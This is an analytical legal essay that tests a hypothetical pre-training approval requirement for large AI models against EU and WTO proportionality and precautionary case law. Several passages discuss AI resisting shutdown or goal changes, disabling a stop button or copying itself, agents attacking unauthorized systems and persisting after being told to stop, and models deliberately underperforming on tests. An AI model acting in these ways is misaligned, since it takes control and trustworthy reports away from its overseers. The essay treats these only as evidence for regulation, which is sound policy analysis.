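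Pfizer argued that little harm had occurred. It said that Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics might replace any that failed, and that only patients with weak immune systems were in danger. The court answered that antibiotic resistance was a worldwide problem, that doctors benefit from a choice of drugs, and that vulnerable patients deserve protection. It also described resistance as a "virtually irreversible phenomenon" with serious long-term effects. The institutions could therefore protect drugs that doctors hardly used yet.

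How probable a harm must be is a separate question from how well science must support it. The court left probability to the political authorities, who decide what level of risk is unacceptable and may consider how severe, lasting or delayed the harm would be. A legislature could therefore refuse to tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction even if it tolerated the same chance of a minor injury. But the court did not allow governments to act on conjecture. They must show that a risk has scientific support, however terrible the outcome would be.

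### Why the ban was not disproportionate

The ban had to be proportionate as well as based on a well-supported risk. The court treated cost-benefit analysis as a specific form of the proportionality principle in cases about managing risk, so it considered Pfizer's complaints about the two together.

Pfizer argued that the ban missed the main cause of resistance in people, which many scientists thought was the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine. The court replied that a measure can be suitable without being the only one needed. Better prescribing would complement the ban, not replace it. The same answer would apply to the objection that the test measure leaves other AI dangers untouched, such as the misuse of smaller models.

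Industry groups made the more serious objection that the ban might increase the danger. They argued that without growth promoters, animals would fall ill more often and farmers would give them more antibiotics as medicine. The court could test this prediction because Sweden had banned antibiotics as feed additives in 1986. Animal health in Sweden suffered considerably for about three years, but then better hygiene overcame the problems and total antibiotic use in livestock fell. Productivity returned to its earlier level except in pig farming, where it remained 2% lower. Pig farmers lost 74 million Swedish kronor in income and poultry farmers lost 12 million.

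The court acknowledged that Sweden might have had an easier time than countries with more intensive farming. But the experts disagreed about how much worse the results would be elsewhere, and this was not enough to show that the ban was manifestly inappropriate, as the court's lenient standard for agricultural policy required. A government that adopted the test measure would want a similar record from a country that had already tried it. Because the measure is hypothetical, no such record exists, and estimates of its cost would be open to dispute, like estimates of the danger.

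The court dismissed the whole case. According to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the ban was "not a disproportionate measure" compared with the aim of protecting human health, despite the uncertainty about the link. Pfizer had to show that the institutions had made a mistake, and it failed. In free-movement cases, by contrast, the burden falls on the member state.

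### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), published while *Pfizer* was pending, explained how the Commission intended to apply the principle. The document is guidance and does not change EU law, but the court largely reaffirmed its principles when it decided the case.

Under the guidelines, officials may turn to precaution once they have identified a possible harm and scientists have evaluated it as completely as they can but still cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Officials should not use the lack of a proven cause or a numerical probability as an excuse for doing nothing. They should even consider the views of a minority of scientists, provided those scientists are recognized as credible. An AI regulator would therefore need to show that the researchers who expect a catastrophe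 are doing serious science, but not that they are in the majority.

Officials who invoke precaution still have to decide what to do. The Commission lists options from funding research to passing binding law, and accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the right response. If officials act, the measure should meet several conditions, three of which matter most when it is strict.

- **Proportionality.** Officials should fit the measure to their chosen level of protection, meaning the amount of remaining risk they have decided to accept, and should not aim at zero risk. The Commission says that a total ban "may not be a proportional response" in some cases but may be the only possible response in others.
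- **Costs and benefits.** Officials should compare acting with not acting, over both the short and the long term. They should include an economic analysis where this is appropriate and feasible, but also consider how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. Public health carries more weight than economic considerations.
- **Review.** Officials should re-examine the measure as science advances. They may keep it as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society.

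The passage on bans contradicts the claim that proportionality rules out strict measures. As under Article 5(4), the choice between a ban and a milder measure depends on the level of protection officials set. The evidence threshold limits their freedom, since even officials who want a very high level of protection must show that the risk is more than conjecture.

The review condition could make the test measure easier to defend, because a halt that ends when the evidence improves burdens developers less than a permanent one. But the Commission ties review to scientific progress, not a date. If AI safety research made no progress, a temporary halt could continue indefinitely without violating the guidelines.

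The Commission also lets lawmakers decide who must produce the missing evidence. EU law already requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For other products, consumers or public authorities usually have to demonstrate the danger. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the guidelines, officials may shift this burden to producers case by case but not for all products. The test measure would shift it for one class of AI models, so its supporters would have to justify the shift for that class.

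### Thresholds outside the EU

International bodies have not agreed on a single threshold. EPRS (2015), a paper from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the precautionary principle has no universally accepted definition and that interpretations differ mainly in how much uncertainty should prompt action. It adds that most experts do not think the principle requires any particular measure, such as a ban.

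The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has one of the more precise rules. Members normally need scientific evidence for a health restriction that affects trade. If the evidence is insufficient, they may restrict a product provisionally based on "available pertinent information", but they must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

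In a dispute over growth hormones, the WTO's Appellate Body overturned a panel's finding that the agreement required a numerical risk assessment establishing some minimum degree of risk. Governments may rely on qualitative evidence, and disagreement among qualified scientists may itself indicate that the science is uncertain. Although these rules do not govern the training of AI models, they show that an international court-like body can enforce an evidence threshold without demanding a probability, which would be hard to provide for an AI catastrophe.

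The WTO rule and *Pfizer* set out when governments may act, but neither makes it unlawful for them not to act.

### Do states already have to act on AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Experts disagree about the size of that risk but, in the authors' view, generally accept that it is not zero. Because the harm would be total and irreversible, the authors apply the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they interpret as requiring states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

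The first step is too weak to support the argument. A merely "non-zero" risk does not meet the threshold in *Pfizer*, because nobody can prove that any activity has zero risk. If a non-zero risk were enough, states would have a duty to guard against every disaster anyone could describe.

Druzin and his co-authors also describe how a catastrophe might happen, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A nuclear war might leave survivors, so this figure does not measure belief in extinction. Druzin and his co-authors add that the same respondents put the odds of an extinction-level catastrophe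 at 10% or higher, but cite a second survey for this figure as well, so its origin is unclear. A survey can establish that informed people take a danger seriously but not that they are right, whereas the expert reports in *Pfizer* were supported by laboratory studies.

Whether the precautionary principle applies beyond the environment is also disputed. The Rio Declaration and the EC Treaty both tied it to the environment. The Commission argued that the principle's scope was much wider and covered human, animal and plant health, and *Pfizer* confirmed that it applied to a health measure in agricultural policy. Under EU law, extending the principle to AI would therefore be a fairly small step, since protecting human health includes preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

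The step is harder to justify in international law. The Commission called precaution a "full-fledged and general principle of international law", but it inferred this from environmental agreements and trade rules on health. The specialists Sunstein consulted disagreed about whether precaution was binding custom. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has expanded to cover any threat to humanity's existence, but they acknowledge that its exact legal contours remain contested. It would be odd for international law to require caution about a damaged wetland but not about human extinction. That is a good reason for states to extend the principle, but it does not prove that they have done so.

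Even if the duty exists, it would not require the test measure. A state could try to meet the duty with reporting duties, safety research or international negotiations. The Commission's guidelines leave the choice between these responses, or doing nothing, to political judgment. The argument is more useful for defending strict measures than for compelling them, because a government that adopted the test measure could cite the duty to protect life as part of its aim.

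### When decisive evidence would come too late

The EU's scientific committee advised waiting for more data on virginiamycin. That was sensible if resistance develops gradually, because doctors would notice the first failed treatments and officials could then ban the additive and preserve at least some of the drug's usefulness. The court was less willing to take that risk because resistance is so hard to reverse.

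Human extinction is an extreme version of the same problem, because the event that proved the danger would leave nobody to act on the proof. Druzin and colleagues discuss a possible "fast takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence within months or even minutes. They accept that this may be impossible, because each improvement might yield less than the one before. If it is possible, regulators might get no usable warning. The EU's AI Act requires people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar, "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button does not help if the system has already disabled it or copied itself elsewhere.

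A record without catastrophes also provides little reassurance about rare ones. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that AI carries no risk of catastrophe and that it carries a risk of one in a thousand every year. If the risk exists, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 0.999^10, or about 99%. After ten such years, the observer should lower the probability that AI carries this risk from 50% to only about 49.75%.

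To ban something whose dangers it would discover too late, a government still needs a theory of the danger that makes predictions researchers can check before a catastrophe. Otherwise, a vivid story about an experiment that destroys the world could justify a ban, since nobody could collect evidence for that in time either. The rule against conjecture exists partly to exclude such stories. Bostrom's argument makes checkable predictions to some extent. If advanced systems would resist being switched off, weaker systems might show signs of the same behavior, and researchers can look for those signs.

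Governments have considered regulating on this basis. A California bill would have barred developers from training the largest AI models until they could fully shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A legislative analysis described the concern behind the bill as catastrophic harm from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Regulators can draw conclusions about an unstudied case from similar ones, even if this concern sounds like conjecture. In a separate case decided on the same day as *Pfizer*, the court accepted a ban on another of the four antibiotics without a specific scientific opinion, because enough was known about related drugs. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a much larger model may differ from smaller ones in ways that two related antibiotics do not.

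People who want AI policy to follow strong evidence reasonably worry that a rule based on a mistaken theory may impose large burdens and still miss the real danger. But developers control access to their most advanced models, so if regulators may act only on proof, developers have an incentive not to look for it. Requiring developers to produce evidence before training removes this incentive. Lawmakers could also begin with a milder rule that requires developers to test their models and publish the results, then use those results to decide whether a halt is justified. This plan works only if warning signs appear before a catastrophe.

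### Applying the threshold to the test measure

To defend the test measure under *Pfizer*, a government would need an independent scientific assessment covering each step from training a large model to losing control of it. Different kinds of evidence support different steps.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Informed people take the danger seriously | Whether their estimates are accurate |
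| An AI agent breaks into computers that its operators did not authorize it to enter | Instructions and safeguards can fail outside the laboratory | Whether people could still stop a much more capable system |
| A developer classes its own model as critically dangerous for cyberattacks | The developer believes the model can do serious damage | Whether the model would do so without a person directing it |
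| A model passes its safety tests | The tests found no dangerous behavior | Whether the tests would have found it |

Unauthorized action by an AI agent is the most direct evidence in the table. Once an agent has attacked an outside organization's systems without permission, a regulator no longer has to guess whether AI can exceed its instructions. The risk of further unauthorized attacks would then easily pass the threshold. To cause extinction, however, the system would also have to keep enough control of computers and other resources to survive attempts to stop it, and act in a way that killed everyone. If the operators discover the attack and shut the agent down, the incident shows that safeguards can fail, but also that people could recover that time.

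How much such an incident should change an estimate of extinction risk depends on how surprising the incident would be if AI were not catastrophically dangerous. Suppose regulators think it equally likely that advanced AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and that it carries none. Their overall estimate is then 1%, the figure used for the test measure. Suppose also that they think an unauthorized attack would be 80% likely if AI is dangerous but only 20% likely if it is not. After an attack, the dangerous possibility becomes 80% likely and their estimate rises to 1.6%. If careless testing made such attacks almost equally likely in both cases, say 80% and 70%, the estimate would rise only to about 1.07%.

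The same event can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on its causes. Investigators would need to know whether the agent was following an ambiguous instruction, exploiting a badly configured test, or persisting after its operators told it to stop. Persistence would be stronger evidence, because it is closer to what the theory of lost control predicts. An incident report that gave only the number of affected computers would be of little use here.

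A developer's warning about its own model is similarly hard to interpret. Companies have commercial reasons to play down danger, which makes an admission more credible, but they may also exaggerate a model's power to impress customers, or classify it cautiously before they have finished testing. An independent assessment would help establish which explanation is correct. A model that is very good at cyberattacks may be dangerous mainly because criminals could misuse it, which calls for different safeguards from those needed for a model that launches attacks without being instructed to.

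A court that followed *Pfizer* could reasonably find, on this kind of evidence, that the danger of losing control of advanced AI is more than hypothetical. The Council was able to ban virginiamycin when scientists had documented resistance in animals but not its transfer to people. Documented cases of unauthorized action by AI agents would similarly be evidence of an early step toward loss of control. But the later steps depend more on theory in the AI case. Researchers could study how bacteria exchange genes in a living gut, but they cannot run an equivalent experiment on a system capable of overpowering humanity. A court might accept the theory if independent experts had examined it and the government answered their objections at the same scientific level. It would have much less reason to accept a probability such as 1% as an established fact.

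A government might try to avoid this weakness by basing the test measure on unauthorized cyberattacks alone. The evidence would be stronger, but the harm would be far smaller, so a two-year delay costing $2 trillion would be harder to justify. Better security around tests, or limits on what agents can reach, might deal with that harm without stopping training. If the government relies on the risk of extinction instead, the harm is large enough to support a strict measure, but the government has to defend the weakest part of the evidence.

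## Testing whether a milder measure would do

Evidence that a danger is real does not establish that the test measure is proportionate. An opponent can still argue that the measure would not reduce the danger (an objection about suitability) or that a less burdensome one would reduce it just as much (an objection about necessity).

### Training that moves abroad

Suitability is usually the easier stage for a government, because a measure only has to contribute to its aim, as the ban in *Pfizer* did. It is harder to show for the test measure, because a developer barred from training a model in one country can try to train it in another. A catastrophe that kills everyone would do so wherever the model was trained, so a country gains nothing by stopping a project that goes ahead unchanged elsewhere.

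A measure that covers only some AI training can still serve its aim, even if some of that training moves abroad. Suppose one country adopts the test measure alone, half of the 1.0% risk comes from training there, and the measure cuts the risk from any training it covers by a tenth. If no developer leaves, the total risk falls to 0.95%. If 40% of the country's training moves abroad and stays just as dangerous, the total falls only to 0.97%, so the measure loses 40% of its effect.

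The rule defeats its aim if the training that moves to another country becomes sufficiently more dangerous, perhaps because the new host has weaker security or no capable regulator. If 40% of the training moves, the benefit is cancelled when that portion becomes 15% more dangerous. The break-even increase in danger is r(1 − m)/m, where r is the proportional cut in risk for training that stays (here 0.1) and m is the share that moves. This increase is 90% if a tenth of the training moves and 2.5% if four-fifths moves.

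Relocation can also leave a rule suitable but unnecessary. In the invented figures, evaluation and reporting duties cut risk by 3%, and they would give developers less reason to relocate. If the test measure drove away more than 70% of the country's training and these duties drove away none, they would protect people better with less burden. A government could reduce the incentive to leave by requiring an accepted safety case for every large model sold in its market, wherever the model was trained. This would work best in a country whose customers developers cannot do without, though it would not stop a company from training a model abroad for its own use.

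Activity that shifts to something less dangerous is much less of a problem. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), a WTO case about a French ban on asbestos, Canada objected that manufacturers would switch to substitutes, such as cellulose and glass fibres, that might also be harmful. The Appellate Body replied that the evidence showed the substitutes were less risky, and that a state may stop the spread of a very dangerous product while allowing a less dangerous one in its place. By the same reasoning, the test measure would remain suitable if developers responded by training smaller and safer models.

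### Gaps that a government chooses

A government chooses its own exemptions, even though it cannot legislate for every foreign laboratory. In *Australia–Salmon* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on Australia's ban on uncooked salmon, which Australia defended as protection against fish diseases. Australia let in frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested these were at least as likely to bring in disease. The Appellate Body found the difference in treatment arbitrary or unjustifiable and concluded that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. In *The Weakest Link*, Atik (2004) also treats the inconsistency between Australia's levels of protection as the basis of the violation.

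The exemptions mattered partly as evidence of Australia's motives. A 1995 draft report had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the final 1996 report recommended keeping the ban, and Australia did not explain the change. The panel that first heard the case suspected pressure from the domestic salmon industry. The Appellate Body accepted the unexplained reversal as one factor among several, but not as proof by itself.

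The same reasoning applies to AI training, although WTO rules on animal health do not. If a government applied the test measure to foreign companies but exempted equally dangerous projects by domestic companies, a court could reasonably doubt that safety was the aim. It would not have the same reason for doubt just because other countries had not adopted the measure.

### What counts as an equal alternative

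A milder measure that achieves less does not count as an alternative at the necessity stage. The UK Supreme Court applied this requirement to alcohol prices in *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017). Drinks producers had challenged a Scottish law that set a minimum price for each unit of alcohol, proposed at 50 pence. Both sides accepted that a minimum price was suited to the law's aim, according to the McCabe Centre's *Setting a price floor for alcohol*, but the producers argued that a higher tax would work equally well and restrict trade less.

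The lower court had agreed that a tax would disrupt trade less, but not that it would work as well. The Scottish law targeted the harm from cheap alcohol, especially extremely heavy drinking in deprived communities. The government's policy memorandum, quoted in the case summary *Scotch Whisky Association and Others v The Lord Advocate and Another*, explained that a tax would also raise the price of expensive drinks and so fall more heavily on moderate drinkers. Scottish Legal News' *Minimum unit pricing prevails as Supreme Court dismisses Scotch Whisky Association appeal* reports that the Supreme Court accepted that EU rules would allow taxes that varied with narrow bands of alcoholic strength, but still rejected the idea that a tax would work as well.

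The result depended on how the judges described the aim. If Scotland had only wanted people to drink less on average, a tax would have been a much stronger alternative. The EU's Court of Justice, which considered the case first, had been more receptive to a tax. Its 2015 ruling, summarized in TaxLive's *Scotch Whisky Association*, treated higher excise duties as a possibly less restrictive option and left the national court to decide. Dunne's *Minimum Alcohol Pricing* contrasts the two courts' approaches and concludes that they show how elusive the proportionality criterion is.

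As the UK Supreme Court pointed out, the suitability and necessity stages do not address whether an aim is worth what it takes to achieve it. A critic of the test measure may be right that $2 trillion is too much to pay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, but that objection belongs to the balancing stage.

### Setting the level of protection first

To decide whether an alternative achieves the aim, a court needs to know how much protection the state wants. In *Australia–Salmon*, the Appellate Body treated the level of protection as an objective and the ban as an instrument for reaching it. The state, not the judges, chooses the objective, and it must do so before choosing the instrument. It doesn't have to express the level of protection as a number, but it must define the level clearly enough for a court to apply the test.

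To challenge a measure successfully under the WTO rule, a complainant must identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the state's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less.

With these invented figures, a ceiling of 0.9% excludes reporting duties and makes the permanent ban unnecessary, but a higher or lower ceiling would favor a different option.

| Highest chance of catastrophe the government accepts | Evaluation and reporting duties (0.97%) | Test measure (0.9%) | Permanent ban (0.85%) |
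|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97% | Sufficient | More than needed | More than needed |
| 0.9% | Falls short | Sufficient | More than needed |
| 0.85% | Falls short | Falls short | Sufficient |
| No stated ceiling | Survives | Survives | Survives |

States may set the level of risk they accept very low. The Appellate Body said in *Australia–Salmon* that a state may even choose zero risk, provided that the danger is ascertainable and more than theoretical. France came close to choosing zero risk for asbestos, since it aimed to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. Canada proposed "controlled use", under which people would keep working with asbestos but take precautions. The panel found that even careful use could leave a significant risk of disease, and it especially doubted that the precautions would work in the building industry and among people doing their own repairs. The Appellate Body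 held that France could not reasonably be expected to adopt an alternative that continued the risk it wanted to halt.

Australia had weakened its position by declaring that it wanted only to reduce the risk to "very low levels", although its ban reflected a zero-risk level. A milder measure that achieved a very low risk could therefore have replaced the ban. The government's report had listed five options, ranging from heat treatment to gutting the fish, but had not substantially assessed how much each would reduce the overall risk of disease. Without that information, the Appellate Body could not determine whether any of them was good enough, so it left the question of necessity undecided.

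This did not save the ban, because the Appellate Body also found that Australia had no proper risk assessment. Australia's report often described harm as possible without evaluating how likely it was, either in words or in numbers. Australia lifted the 24-year-old ban in July 1999. Champness reports in *Australia backs down on salmon imports* that Australia instead required the fish to be headed, gutted, washed and inspected. Canada challenged the new rules too, but Taylor notes that a WTO panel upheld all but one provision.

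A government that adopted the test measure should therefore assess the alternatives as carefully as the danger. It would need evidence that evaluation and reporting duties leave more risk than it accepts, which is hard to obtain. In the invented figures, the two options differ by 0.07 percentage points, but no real regulator could measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. A qualitative argument may be more credible. The test measure stops anyone from training a dangerous model, whereas reporting duties alone only ensure that officials know about it.

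### Can a government choose any ceiling it likes?

If judges accept whatever level the state selects, the state could choose a measure first and then announce a ceiling that only this measure meets. A ceiling of exactly 0.9% would therefore look suspicious. WTO law limits this tactic somewhat. The level must be reasonably clear, the state should consider the aim of minimizing harm to trade, and it may not treat similar dangers in arbitrarily different ways. A government that tolerated a 2% chance of extinction from engineered viruses would have to explain why it allowed only 0.9% from AI.

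Setting the ceiling at zero creates a different problem, because none of the invented options brings the risk to zero. On a literal reading of the WTO test, no alternative then achieves the chosen level, so none can displace even a very wasteful measure. A court would probably want to compare how far each option falls short. Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials should not aim at zero risk, which avoids the difficulty. A strict measure is easier to defend with an achievable ceiling than with a ceiling of zero, which no rule could meet.

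If the government states no ceiling, the necessity stage removes only measures that impose a greater burden without providing better protection. Suppose a second version of the test measure delayed training by three years, cost $3 trillion and required approval from three bodies that all checked the same things. If it still left a 0.9% chance of catastrophe, it would fail, because the original version achieves the same result with a smaller burden. The reporting duties, the original test measure and the permanent ban would all survive, since each increase in burden provides some additional protection.

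Under the fallback rule in *Australia–Salmon*, a panel may infer a state's level of protection from the measure the state applied if the state has not stated that level clearly enough. The panel would then take 0.9% as the level for the test measure, and reporting duties would again fall short. The Appellate Body intended this rule to stop states from escaping review by being vague, but it also means that a weaker measure does not count as equal just because a state has left its level unstated.

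### Choosing how much testing to require

Researchers have begun to work out what "equally effective" means for tests of AI models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much evaluation a regulator may demand. The article grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies. Nine of the 22 authors list the AI Office as an affiliation, though all write in a personal capacity.

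One paper measures an evaluation's effectiveness by how much it reveals about the risk, and proposes four criteria for deciding whether that is enough to make the evaluation suitable.

- **Realistic:** The test reflects real conditions. For cyberattacks, these include incomplete information, noisy data and human behavior.
- **Sensitive:** The test detects meaningful changes in performance. It cannot do this if every model gets nearly everything right, or nearly everything wrong.
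- **Specific:** The test measures something relevant to the danger, such as an ability that an attacker would need.
- **Rigorous:** The test is valid and reliable and follows technical standards.

A test can meet each criterion more or less fully, and Mougan and colleagues set no pass mark. They leave regulators to decide case by case, with advice from scientists.

To assess necessity, they compare what an evaluation reveals with the burden it imposes. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, as well as its intrusiveness, for instance if evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt its use. An evaluation is necessary for the level of effectiveness it achieves if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. If every possible evaluation is plotted on a graph of burden against effectiveness, the necessary ones form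 a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden.

### Three tests of hacking ability

The article illustrates the method with the example of a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that test whether a model can do this.

Of the three benchmarks, HonestCyberEval takes the fewest resources to run. It shows the model the relevant code, into which researchers have deliberately inserted flaws. A real attacker gets no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, which makes it easier to see where a model fails. However, it takes more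 computation and requires evaluators to set up several connected systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws, so its results are statistically more reliable, but it appears to take the most resources.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each benchmark offers some evaluations on the frontier. HonestCyberEval is cheaper than CyberGym but reveals less, so it cannot displace it on cost alone. This conclusion is plausible but rests on a qualitative comparison, as the article reports no costs or scores for the three benchmarks. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the article, also helped to create HonestCyberEval. Mougan and colleagues say that researchers still need methods for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective.

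A regulator could begin with a cheap test, rather than choosing one benchmark in advance, and stop if the model clearly fails. If the result is ambiguous, the model does too well for the test to be informative, or other signs point to a higher risk, the regulator could require BountyBench and then CyberGym. Testing would continue until evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues think this approach also fits the precautionary principle, since reaching adequate confidence should count heavily in favor of further testing. The approach assumes that failure shows a lack of ability. If a model failed because of poor instructions from the evaluators or because it was deliberately underperforming, stopping after the first test would be a mistake.

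The article is about evaluation duties, not bans, and its measure of effectiveness would have to change before anyone could apply it to the test measure. A test reduces danger only if somebody acts on the information it provides. These tests also require an existing model, while the test measure applies before training. A developer could test earlier models and use the results in its safety case, but would still have to show what those results imply about a more capable successor.

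The frontier can easily be adapted by measuring effectiveness as protection instead of information. In the invented figures, protection and cost both rise from reporting duties to the test measure to the permanent ban, so all three lie on the frontier. The necessity stage does not determine which of them to choose. Mougan and colleagues leave that choice to balancing, where regulators consider how dangerous the model seems, how certain they are and how much the company can bear. They say the choice ultimately requires a normative judgment, which science can inform but not replace.

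### Cheaper is not the same as equally effective

A cheaper measure that protects less is not an equal alternative, though people arguing about necessity often treat it as one. Someone might say that the test measure is unnecessary because reporting duties provide some of the safety at a tiny fraction of the cost. That may be a good reason to prefer reporting duties, but they would still provide less safety. The argument therefore belongs at the balancing stage, where its proponent would have to defend accepting the extra risk.

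Proportionality can become more permissive than the legal test requires if officials treat any milder option that helps somewhat as an equal alternative. Almost no strict measure can then pass, since a weaker rule is nearly always available. This bias comes from how officials apply the test. The test itself adds a smaller bias because the necessity stage, like Article 5(4), limits how strict a measure can be but sets no minimum.

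Supporters of reporting duties could reply that the difference is too small to matter. Mougan and colleagues let regulators treat two evaluations as equally effective if the difference is negligible. But whether a difference is negligible depends on the harm. A gap of 0.07 percentage points in the chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 5.6 million expected deaths, which is hard to call negligible.

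Opponents of the test measure would do better to propose a package of milder rules. Suppose that stronger protection against theft of model weights lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points and compulsory shutdown plans lowered it by another 0.03. With the 0.03 from reporting duties, the package would bring the chance down to 0.9%. If it also cost less than the test measure and didn't delay training, the test measure would fail at the necessity stage. But the reductions can be added only if the three rules prevent different catastrophes. If stronger security and shutdown plans would both stop the same disaster, the sum counts it twice, and the package may leave the chance above the ceiling.

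A government does not have to search for every such combination. The EU's Court of Justice said in the whisky case that a state need not prove that "no other conceivable measure" would achieve its aim. But if opponents put forward a specific package with evidence that it works, the government would need its own evidence that the package leaves too much risk.

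## Weighing the interests with the legal weight formula

If no milder measure would reduce the risk as much as the test measure, a court applying the full proportionality test must still decide whether the burden is excessive. Many scholars doubt that judges can do this rationally. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that judges weigh interests "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy (2003) quotes this objection in *On Balancing and Subsumption* and answers it with a formula for weighing interests.

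### How the formula works

Under Alexy's Law of Balancing, the more a measure harms one interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. To apply this law, a judge gives each interest three values.

- Seriousness (I) is how badly the interest suffers: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. For the restricted interest, the judge grades the effect of the measure. For the protected interest, the judge grades what would happen without it.
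- Abstract weight (W) is the importance of the interest apart from the case. Alexy says that the right to life outranks general freedom of action. He allows the values 1, 2 and 4 here too, and equal weights cancel out.
- Reliability (R) is how well supported the factual premises are: 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

The judge multiplies the three values for each interest, then divides the score of the restricted interest by the score of the protected one:

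(I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The measure is disproportionate if the result is above 1, and the protected interest prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which according to *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* leaves the legislature free to adopt the measure or not, so the law is not annulled.

Alexy takes his examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Health warnings on cigarettes were a light burden on tobacco companies, while the health risks of smoking were serious, so the warnings were clearly proportionate. In another case, a satirical magazine had called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court had awarded him damages. The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It judged that the first insult did moderate harm at most, so damages for it were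 disproportionate. It considered the second a serious humiliation, so the two interests weighed equally and that part of the award could stand.

Alexy's second law says that the more heavily an interference with a constitutional right weighs, the more certain its factual premises must be. His example is the court's decision to uphold a criminal ban on cannabis, although the legislature's claims about the drug's dangers were only plausible. Even if those dangers were serious (4), multiplying by 1/2 for plausibility reduced their weight to 2. The ban could then survive only if it interfered with liberty moderately (2) at most. Alexy infers this grade from the outcome, since the court never stated it.

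No court is bound to perform this calculation. Alexy offers it as a model of legal reasoning in which the numbers stand for judgments that a court must justify with arguments. Gorzoni, in *Structuring balancing within rational standards?*, finds the same elements in a German ruling and says that courts need not mention the formula. But Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, finds that the Constitutional Court reasons as Alexy describes when it settles disputes between private parties or upholds a law, but relies on much narrower grounds when it strikes a law down. A company challenging the test measure would be asking a court to strike down a law, so even in Germany the model might be a poor guide to the result.

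### Scoring the test measure

The following illustrative calculation does not come from Alexy or any court. The test measure counts as a serious restriction on developers' freedom to do business. This restriction is certain because developers can no longer train large models without approval once the rule takes effect. The catastrophe also counts as serious, but the premises for expecting it are uncertain.

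| Assumption | Restriction | Catastrophe, plausible premises | Catastrophe, premises not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious restriction, equal abstract weights | 4 | 2: measure fails | 1: measure fails |
| Moderate restriction, equal abstract weights | 2 | 2: tie, measure stands | 1: measure fails |
| Serious restriction, life has abstract weight 4 and business freedom 1 | 4 | 8: measure stands | 4: tie, measure stands |

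With equal abstract weights, a serious restriction fails even though the alternative is a risk that everyone dies. Supporters could argue that the restriction is only moderate, since requiring a few companies to get approval before training very large models is hardly worse than a criminal ban on cannabis, which was moderate at most. Opponents could answer that Alexy would grade a total ban on tobacco products as serious. The test measure is less than a total ban, but its two-year delay is still a heavy burden.

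Giving life more abstract weight helps the measure more. Alexy supports ranking life above general freedom of action, but he does not say that life should count four times as much as business freedom. If life counted only twice as much, the two interests would tie on plausible premises, and the measure would fail on weaker ones.

When the catastrophe scores 8 and the restriction 4, the formula may imply that the state must act, because Alexy gives the legislature a free choice only in a tie. This would make the formula less one-sided than Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which limits only excessive action. The Spanish-language article *Una vez más* criticizes the formula on this point, arguing that Alexy's two laws only limit discretion and do not establish which interest must prevail. On that view, a score of 8 to 4 would permit the test measure but not require it.

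### Why the formula favors permission

The measure fails with equal weights partly because the scale has a maximum. An accident that kills a hundred people and a catastrophe that kills everyone would both score 4 for seriousness, the same as the harm to the reservist whom the magazine called a "cripple". Abstract weights can distinguish life from personal honor, but they don't account for the number of lives at stake.

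The other reason is the discount for uncertainty. The weakest reliability grade, for premises that are not evidently false, divides a score by four, which is enough to reduce a serious harm to a light one. At this grade, a catastrophe that kills everyone therefore scores the same as a light harm that is certain. Someone calculating expected deaths would discount a one-in-a-thousand chance far more, but would also count all 8 billion people. Alexy's formula discounts uncertain harms without giving extra weight to the largest ones.

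The discount should also apply to opponents' predictions. The test measure would certainly restrict developers, but the $2 trillion cost is a forecast, and so is any claim that the delay would hold up new medicines. A judge who counted these losses in full but halved the weight of the catastrophe would add a bias that the formula does not contain.

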